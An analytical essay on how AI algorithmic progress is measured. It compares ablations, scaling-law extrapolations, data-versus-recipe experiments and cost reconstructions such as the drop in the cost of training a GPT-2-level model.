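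The measured gain from better chess software can differ depending on whether the test runs a new engine on an old computer or an old engine on a new one, because programmers tune engines to the machines of their day. The gain can also depend on thinking time, just as the gain from a training method can depend on the compute budget. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which proposes a match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, warns that the Stockfish team's tests of new versions against old ones inflate the gain in Elo. In her 2013 survey, Katja Grace estimated software's contribution less directly, as the Elo gain that faster hardware couldn't explain.

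Rating lists are better for spotting jumps in performance than for separating their causes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the Elo rating of the top program on a long-running Swedish list and finds that it rose almost linearly. No program appeared ten or more years ahead of the trend. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress, and part of it came from the list's testers switching to faster machines.

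The best-known change in method since then came in August 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Vondele's 400-fold figure includes this change but doesn't separate it from ten years of other improvements. Measuring its effect would require matches between the versions just before and just after the change, at several thinking times. Those matches still wouldn't count the compute used to train the network, which the hand-written evaluation function had not needed.

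### Reinforcement learning for language models

Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare versions of this method. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems not used in training.

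They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

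Some changes to the method raised A, the ceiling on the pass rate. Computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method would never reach a pass rate of 0.55, however long it ran, so the improvement has no finite compute-equivalent gain for targets between the two ceilings.

Other changes mainly affected the slope, B. One kept the processors busier by letting the model keep writing solutions while its parameters were being updated. This raised B substantially but hardly changed the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so the change counts as an efficiency gain, although some of that gain would disappear if they counted FLOPs instead.

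Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reverted them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. The ceilings now barely differed, even without the precision fix, and the choices mostly affected the slope. Going back to an older loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both versions had the same ceiling and halfway point, the older loss would need 1.2 times as much compute to match the newer one at four times the halfway compute, and nearly 1.5 times as much at sixteen times. Below the halfway point, the newer loss would do worse. Researchers could therefore pick the wrong method from a small experiment, and Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better on small budgets fall behind on large ones. Epoch AI cites their comparison of published recipes as an example of scale-dependence.

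Results also depend on the base model. A much larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and still beat the 8-billion-parameter one. That comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model, so overall efficiency didn't improve sixfold.

These experiments compare methods at one point in time, so they don't give a yearly rate. Estimating one would require the post-training compute of many models over several years, which developers rarely publish. Khatri and colleagues could cite only scattered figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. In his essay, Ho concluded that there was too little public data to estimate a reliable trend. The main estimate he knew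 of was Anthropic's threefold a year, which the company calls informal and doesn't explain. He also lists a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, but that gain came from introducing a technique once, and the pace of improvement since then is unknown.

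## Testing individual innovations by experiment

Experiments can measure innovations one at a time, which published results don't allow. A researcher trains an older and a newer method on the same data, tunes both, and measures the compute-equivalent gain. If the product of these gains is close to the observational total, that total becomes more credible. If it falls far short, either the experiments left something out or the observational rate doesn't reflect a steady supply of new ideas.

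In an ablation, researchers take a complete modern recipe, revert one component to its older form, and retrain the model. In a scaling experiment, they train a series of models from small to large with each method and fit a curve of loss against compute. Ablations take less compute, but each one measures a gain at a single scale.

### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

Whether a gain depends on scale comes down to the exponents of the two scaling laws. Suppose that an older method and two possible replacements, A and B, follow these invented laws, where E is the loss that no model can remove and c is training compute in units of 10^15 FLOPs:

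older method: L = E + 3.00/c^0.08

method A: L = E + 2.84/c^0.08

method B: L = E + 3.00/c^0.10

For A, setting 2.84/(c/f)^0.08 equal to 3.00/c^0.08 gives a compute-equivalent gain f of (3.00/2.84)^(1/0.08), or about 2. Because c cancels out, A saves about half the compute at any scale. For B, the same step gives f = c^0.2, so the gain grows with compute.

| Older method's compute (FLOPs) | Gain from A | Gain from B |
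|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 100 |

In general, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), where α_old and α_new are the exponents of the older and newer methods. f(C) is constant when the exponents are equal and grows with C when the newer method's exponent is larger. A researcher who had only 10^15 FLOPs to use would adopt A and discard B.

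A method like B also produces apparent progress long after everyone has adopted it. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a study that assumes constant gains will record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

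### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out whether known innovations could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published results.

The researchers ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate after each change and measured the gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every altered version could reach. Each row of the table compares two versions of this model that differ in one component.

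| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling values inside the network) | before each attention step | after it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) | AdamW | stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Encoding of each token's position | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
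| Learning-rate schedule | cosine decay | inverse square-root decay | under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute needed on its own, and together they save less than they would if their separate gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four of the components (all except the optimizer). If the separate gains multiplied, their "Modern Transformer" would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the Modern Transformer compared with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

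The second shortfall mostly repeats the first, because the prediction of 21.7 includes the predicted 3.55 as a factor. Replacing that factor with the measured 1.33 lowers the prediction to about 8. So the experiments provide only one piece of evidence that gains overlap. The size of the overlap also depends on how the gain is measured. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many models, while individual training runs give 2.7 for the Modern Transformer over the Retro one, not far below the predicted 3.55.

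Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of their own generation. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. If so, each ablation measures the effect of the mismatch as well as the component's own contribution, and multiplying the results of several ablations counts the mismatch several times.

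### LSTMs and Transformers across scales

For the scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, using the same web text and tokenizer. The largest model was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. Because the best learning rate changes with model size, they fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each design.

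The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, so the LSTM improves more slowly as compute grows. A Modern Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOPs to reach a loss of 5.3, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. With these exponents, the Modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress since the LSTM is only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOPs, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

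They treat the gain of the Modern Transformer over the Retro one as constant because the two exponents are so close. That is a reasonable reading of small experiments, but if the exponents really are 0.089 and 0.093, the Modern Transformer's advantage would roughly double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOPs. Changing the optimizer made little difference to the exponent, although Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent were noticeably less stable.

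The models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments may miss the Transformer's advantage on long passages.

### Rebuilding the total up to 2023

At small scale, known innovations account for only a small fraction of the observational total. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the Modern Transformer's 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM by estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones, 3 for newer datasets over older ones, and 1.6 for better tokenizers over inefficient ones. The product is 76, about 1/290 of the observational total of 22,000.

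An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per token. For example, Reflection's Beam model has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

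The total is much larger when Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 training budget. The Kaplan Transformer in the table is the Retro Transformer with its compute split between model size and data according to the Kaplan rule.

| Older method | Newer method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Kaplan Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan Transformer | the same design with the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
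| Retro Transformer with the Chinchilla rule | Modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| LSTM | Modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts | about 3,360 |

Only some of this comes from their own training runs. They calculated the 3.7 from the Chinchilla scaling law, using a method much like that of Ho and colleagues. The same calculation puts the gain from using the Chinchilla rule instead of the Kaplan rule at about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOPs and 46 at 10^25. The 2.6 covers changes whose gains they treat as constant, and is close to the 1.33 they measured multiplied by the estimate of 2 they borrowed for mixture-of-experts.

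Two of the steps depend on scale: the one from the LSTM to the Kaplan Transformer and the one from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule. Their gains multiply to 1,309, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the gain that Ho and colleagues measured could therefore have come from developers using more compute with two old ideas.

The reconstructed total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations could explain the gap. Including their small-scale estimates for data and tokenizers would raise the total to about 16,000 and close most of the gap. Byrnes doubts the tokenizer estimate. He thinks it comes from testing a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages, whereas language-model developers have used much the same kind of tokenizer since before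 the Transformer. Without the tokenizer estimate, the total would be about 10,000.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 2.1 a year. The 22,000-fold figure covers only the nine years from 2014, and over that period the reconstruction would amount to a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 3 for Ho and colleagues. The two rates are this close partly by luck, since the margin of error on the observational rate runs from 1.5 to 64. Gundlach and colleagues have also revised the reconstruction. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, about twice the latest figure.

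### How the baseline changes the rate

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, even if every measurement is correct. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last but by the same methods. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, but it doesn't grow at all relative to dense Transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those.

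The 63% is real in that an LSTM would fall further behind every year, but it doesn't help a developer who already uses a Transformer. A trend measured against an old baseline can continue for years without any new method that beats the ones in use, so extrapolating it doesn't predict how fast laboratories will find better algorithms.

The zero in this example depends on mixture-of-experts having a constant twofold gain over dense Transformers, which newer evidence contradicts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that this gain rises with compute as a power law. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, they predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs. They then trained such a model, which uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters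 trained on the same text, while using less than a seventh of the compute. An earlier report from the same group, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), gives an average gain of about threefold between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, also rising with compute.

Both reports come from the Chinese company Ant Group, so they aren't independent, and the most efficient designs appeared after 2023. But they support *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, which argues that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* understates how much of the progress depends on scale. If mixture-of-experts had given a 7-fold gain over dense models in 2023 instead of a 2-fold gain, the total gain over the LSTM would have been about 12,000-fold. In the example, progress measured against dense Transformers would also be positive, though slower than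 against LSTMs.

### Gains that shrink with scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, give a larger role to "compute-independent" innovations, which help at every scale. They wanted to know whether language models would keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips.

From earlier papers, they estimate that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain over the best previous translation systems, and that its benefits depend on scale. The upper figure overstates the architecture's gain because it compares a single Transformer with an ensemble, a set of convolutional networks whose predictions are combined, and ensembles use a lot of compute for the accuracy they add. They classify rotary encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent, with rotary encoding gaining about 1.7-fold over sinusoidal encoding and layer normalization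 about 1.7-fold over an LSTM without it.

They then tested several changes on two small GPT-2-style Transformers, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps and measured how many steps a changed model needed to match the unchanged one's final loss. FlashAttention, which saves time but not FLOPs, hardly changed the number of steps.

| Change to the baseline Transformer | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
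|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the attention calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (reads only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues emphasize that the first three changes helped at both sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. By their definition, a compute-independent innovation should give similar gains at both sizes. Two sizes are far too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, little of the gain would remain at the scale of a leading laboratory's models.

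The lower rows are less reliable. In the published results for the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both finish with a lower loss than the baseline. They must have reached the target in time, so their gains should be at least 1, but the table lists them below 1. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the evidence that these two changes improve with scale is weak.

Combining changes reduced their gains much less here than in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. For the smaller model, the separate gains over the baseline multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. For the larger model, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. The amount of overlap between innovations evidently depends on which components a researcher combines and on the rest of the model.

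Optimizers are a better-tested case of shrinking gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many of the original papers had reported a twofold gain over AdamW, but much of that gain came from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of AdamW itself on a 100-million-parameter model by tuning only the learning rate in a recipe that several of those papers had used as their baseline.

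This shrinkage may come partly from tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Muon, a newer optimizer, kept an advantage of about 40% over AdamW across scales when researchers adjusted its settings correctly for model size.

### How much rests on the LSTM curve

The same problem casts doubt on the largest estimate in the reconstruction, the 352-fold gain of the Kaplan Transformer over the LSTM. No one has trained an LSTM near the scale at which that gain applies. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects to what he calls heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOPs. But if a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM, the LSTM would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOPs to match it, which is more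 than seven orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

Over such long extrapolations, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% (about 0.006) in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs at its measured value. The total gain over the LSTM then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without holding that loss fixed, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this is a less reasonable test because it also moves the curves away from the measured results. The move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so the conclusion that scale-dependent changes dominate is more robust than any particular estimate of the total.

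The fitted exponents have errors of at most 0.001. The greater risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They made several checks, finding that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one at every scale, and that removing dropout, which earlier LSTM researchers had recommended, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they acknowledge that more extensive tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling. Tuning can have a large effect on scaling. When Chen and colleagues gave a modified Transformer the settings they had tuned for a standard one, its better exponent disappeared.

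The xLSTM is a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, a recurrent network, by a team that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Transformers of the Llama 2 design in 672 training runs, using from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The xLSTM had the lower loss for a given amount of compute across the whole range. Part of its advantage is that it needs less compute for long passages, since the compute a Transformer uses for attention grows with the square of the passage length, and the models processed 8,192 tokens at a time.

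The xLSTM results mean that the 352-fold gain is the value of one Transformer recipe over an old LSTM recipe, not the value of attention over recurrence. A different line of research might have closed much of the same gap. The results don't mean that the LSTMs of 2012 were better than they looked, since the xLSTM benefits from many years of later research. Its team also has an obvious interest in its success.

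### Data and newer methods

The reconstruction also leaves out possible progress from training data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments, and from innovations after 2023. Their yearly factor of 2.1 over the LSTM is therefore not an estimate of the current pace, and it is much lower than Ho's best guess of 10. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay although training compute grew little. Bigger gains from old scale-dependent methods can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

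Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on newer designs, because they tuned each one separately and tested their fitted curve at a larger scale. Their most successful method starts training with a shallower network and makes it deeper partway through by copying some of its layers. Its gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20. They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as any run in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted.

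At that scale, they estimate that the gain over a standard Transformer is a factor of 1.8, and they project 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs. They didn't train a standard Transformer with the same budget, so the 1.8 still relies on an extrapolated curve, but one extended by less than a factor of ten. The gain also depends only mildly on scale. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, it grew by a factor of 1.2, whereas by the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, the Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about sixfold.

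No comparable curve exists for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects its benefits to depend strongly on scale, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at much lower scores. But the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate because it follows several other training stages that each affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit.

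## Separating data and hardware use from algorithms

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from published results by measuring how much performance improved, subtracting what extra training compute explains, and crediting the remainder to algorithms. But the remainder also includes gains from better training text, copying from larger models and, in some studies, better use of chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho prefers to call it software progress and thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

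Better chip use enters the residual only when researchers measure training in hours or dollars. How much the residual reflects better data depends mostly on the performance measure. Replying to readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that better training text only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed, unrelated collection of text, but can improve benchmark scores much more. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues used loss on Wikipedia and older text, so it probably includes little progress from better data. Estimates based on benchmarks, such as Scher's, could include a lot.

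### Distillation and synthetic data

The residual includes gains from distillation because, as Ho notes, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the larger model that produced its training examples. For example, DistilBERT's apparent 33-fold gain disappears if they include the compute used to train BERT.

One reader objected to Byrnes's use of distillation to explain falling inference prices, arguing that distillation should lower prices once, when developers first adopt it, and not again until the method itself improves. Byrnes replied that, hypothetically, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a recent Claude Opus might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller student.

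Synthetic data, text that a language model writes or rewrites for training, raises a similar accounting problem. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Maini, Seto and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B rewrite web pages in four styles. Training on 85 billion rewritten tokens worked about as well as training on 300 billion original ones, a roughly threefold reduction in data.

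The threefold figure excludes the compute used for rewriting. A model uses about two FLOPs per parameter for each token it writes, so producing 85 billion tokens takes at least 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Training on 215 billion fewer tokens saves that much only if the new model has more than about 0.9 billion parameters. If the new model is much larger, or developers reuse the text in many runs, the compute used for rewriting is small compared with the savings.

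Larger gains seem possible from mixing web and synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. According to Tramel, synthetic text alone did no better than web text, but a mixture with one third rephrased text made training five to ten times faster.

Whether such gains count as data or algorithmic progress depends partly on definitions. The reader who questioned Byrnes about distillation would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, generated its own training games. Problem sets for reinforcement learning would also be useless without a method for learning from them. These sources may not explain the fast estimates anyway. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models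 and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### Chip use and double counting

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists published utilization figures for large language models.

| Training run | Year | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (single chip) | 2019 | 30% |
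| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38 to 43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The highest utilization figure is less than twice the lowest, with no clear upward trend. Engineers have done a great deal of work on utilization, but much of it only keeps utilization from falling as larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips.

Byrnes warns that counting work to restore hardware utilization as algorithmic progress can count the same gain twice. Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips, communication delays cut utilization from 60% to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. The laboratory now does twice as much arithmetic as before, but an analyst who records both a doubling of compute and a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would calculate a threefold improvement.

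Lower precision creates the same risk of double counting. A new chip may be faster mainly because it can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and engineers then have to make training work at that precision. If the analyst has already counted the chip's higher speed as hardware progress, counting the engineers' success as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's informal figure of fourfold a year includes some of this double counting, but is unsure what Amodei was counting.

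### Old and new recipes on old and new text

The best-known argument for the importance of data is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge relies mostly on his experience in the field and admits to offering little detailed evidence. His main example is Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits its training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge guesses that it would still be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

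The example doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text. Millidge also points to the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. This is good evidence that laboratories value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves.

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a version of this test with public materials. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, optimizer and initial weights. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked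 to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, looking for the best model size each time. They couldn't compare losses between models trained on different corpora, so they used OLMES, a score that combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then measured how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to reach the older one's score. At 10^19 FLOPs, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data (1.51-fold a year) and 3.7-fold for model recipes (1.24-fold a year).

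The gain from data partly reflects how well the text suits the test. Models trained on The Pile, a corpus with many scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer programs, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little to help models answer questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or scientific knowledge might have ranked the corpora differently.

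The gain from recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest, because Patel and Han could carefully tune only the learning rate. For OLMo-2, they used its developers' published settings for models of this size, which may have given it an advantage over the older recipes.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs and fitted the scores with

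score = average + model effect + data effect

This formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores. If the compute savings were independent too, they would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). But moving from the 2019 recipe and corpus to the 2025 pair gave a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The reported range of one standard deviation either way is 1.49- to 1.65-fold a year, or 11- to 20-fold in total, which is still below 44.

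Both results can hold because the formula adds points at a fixed compute budget, while a compute-equivalent gain depends on how fast the score changes with compute. In an invented example, new data add 10 points to a score, a new recipe adds 5, and both together add 15. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the separate gains are 10-fold and 3.2-fold, and the joint gain is their product, 32-fold. But if the score with the new data and recipe together rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase, the joint gain is only 5.6-fold, so the compute gains no longer multiply even though the points still add exactly.

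With Patel and Han's figures, the score of the new pair would only have to rise about 40% faster with compute than the scores after either change alone to turn a 44-fold gain into a 15-fold one.

The additive formula could also fit the grid well overall but poorly where both recipe and corpus are newest, which is the combination that matters here. Noise may also contribute, because Patel and Han trained each combination only once, with about a third of the budget used for the 12.0 and 3.7 figures. Their finding of independence therefore applies to scores, and multiplying the two compute savings overstates the total by a factor of three.

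The overlap also makes the credit for each change depend on the order of the changes, as in Karpathy's experiment with handwritten digits. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, changing the data first credits data with a factor of 12 in the 15-fold gain and the recipe with a factor of only 1.25. Changing the recipe first credits it with a factor of 3.7 and data with about 4.1. On a log scale, data account for 92% of the gain in the first order and 52% in the second, so at least half either way.

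### Whether data matter as much at larger scales

GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Patel and Han doubt that their split would hold for such models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one may absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to train a large model on the same documents dozens of times. The problem is worse for leading models, which developers train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

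Better recipes may matter more at larger scales. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of these recipes was to make large training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory shortages. Small experiments show little of the benefit of an innovation that stops large runs from failing. Gundlach makes the same point in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* about FlashAttention and better ways of dividing work among chips.

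The limited evidence from larger compute budgets is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues (2024) at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, which suggests modest progress from data. But Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, which suggests much more.

Patel and Han also left out tokenizers, synthetic text and material written by experts, and they studied only pretraining. They attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that most recent AI progress came from data. Their combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the small scale, their choice of recipes and corpora, and the different measure of performance.

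### Better text or better use of it

Gundlach, in an essay mainly about the NanoGPT speed records, doubts that better text explains most of the gain from data, and sums up his view as "it is not the data, but how you use it". His example is GPT-2, whose largest version seems to have been trained on about 100 billion tokens. In 2024 Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Matching the smallest version took fewer than 10 billion tokens, roughly a tenfold reduction.

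But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by going over a small corpus many times. Gundlach argues that training on a larger corpus of similar text, without repetition and with a better balance between model size and data, would have achieved much of the same saving. He suspects that better text alone gave a two- to fourfold gain at a fixed amount of data. Together, the data and the way they were used gave a gain of around tenfold or more at some scales.

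Patel and Han's experiment counts somewhat against this view. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Their older models could therefore be trained without repeating much text, so most of the 12-fold gain must have come from the content of the newer corpora, including how closely it matched the test. Larger runs would exhaust OpenWebText, and corpus size would start to matter too. Gundlach himself finds Millidge's argument more convincing for specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

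### The falling cost of GPT-2

All of these improvements together have reduced the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 an hour per processor. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's CORE score, which combines 22 tests, in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for about $73. He describes the run in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, from nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models.

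The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Both the starting and ending costs are based on rental prices, and the first is not what OpenAI actually paid. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data for the drop without dividing the gain among them, but Byrnes suggests a possible division.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | a measured price trend of 30% a year, compounded over seven years |
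| Learning algorithm | 5 | guess |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | guess |
| Data | 8 | guess, based on the much more careful selection of FineWeb-Edu |

The factors multiply to 600, but that doesn't confirm any of them, because Byrnes chose them to be consistent with the total. Doubling one guess and halving another would give the same total.

The split between using fewer FLOPs and paying less for each one can be partly checked. The January run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOPs, according to the log in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. GPT-2's total depends on how many passes it made through its 40 gigabytes of text, and OpenAI did not report that number. Gundlach uses 10 passes, and quotes a note from Epoch AI's database that gives 12 as the most credible number but uses 20 as an average. Each number of passes implies a different split.

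| Assumption | Fall in FLOPs used | Rise in FLOPs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 22-fold | 27-fold |
| 12 passes | 27-fold | 22-fold |
| 20 passes | 44-fold | 13-fold |
| Byrnes's factors | 40-fold (5 × 8) | 15-fold (6 × 2.5) |

Byrnes's factors are therefore plausible if GPT-2 made about 18 passes. If it made only 10 or 12, he gives too much credit to algorithms and data and too little to hardware and its use. We can't tell from this check how much of the 40-fold saving came from algorithms and how much from data, and some of the saving may come from avoiding GPT-2's repeated passes. Patel and Han's 15-fold joint gain is smaller partly because they gave the 2019 recipe the best model size for its budget.

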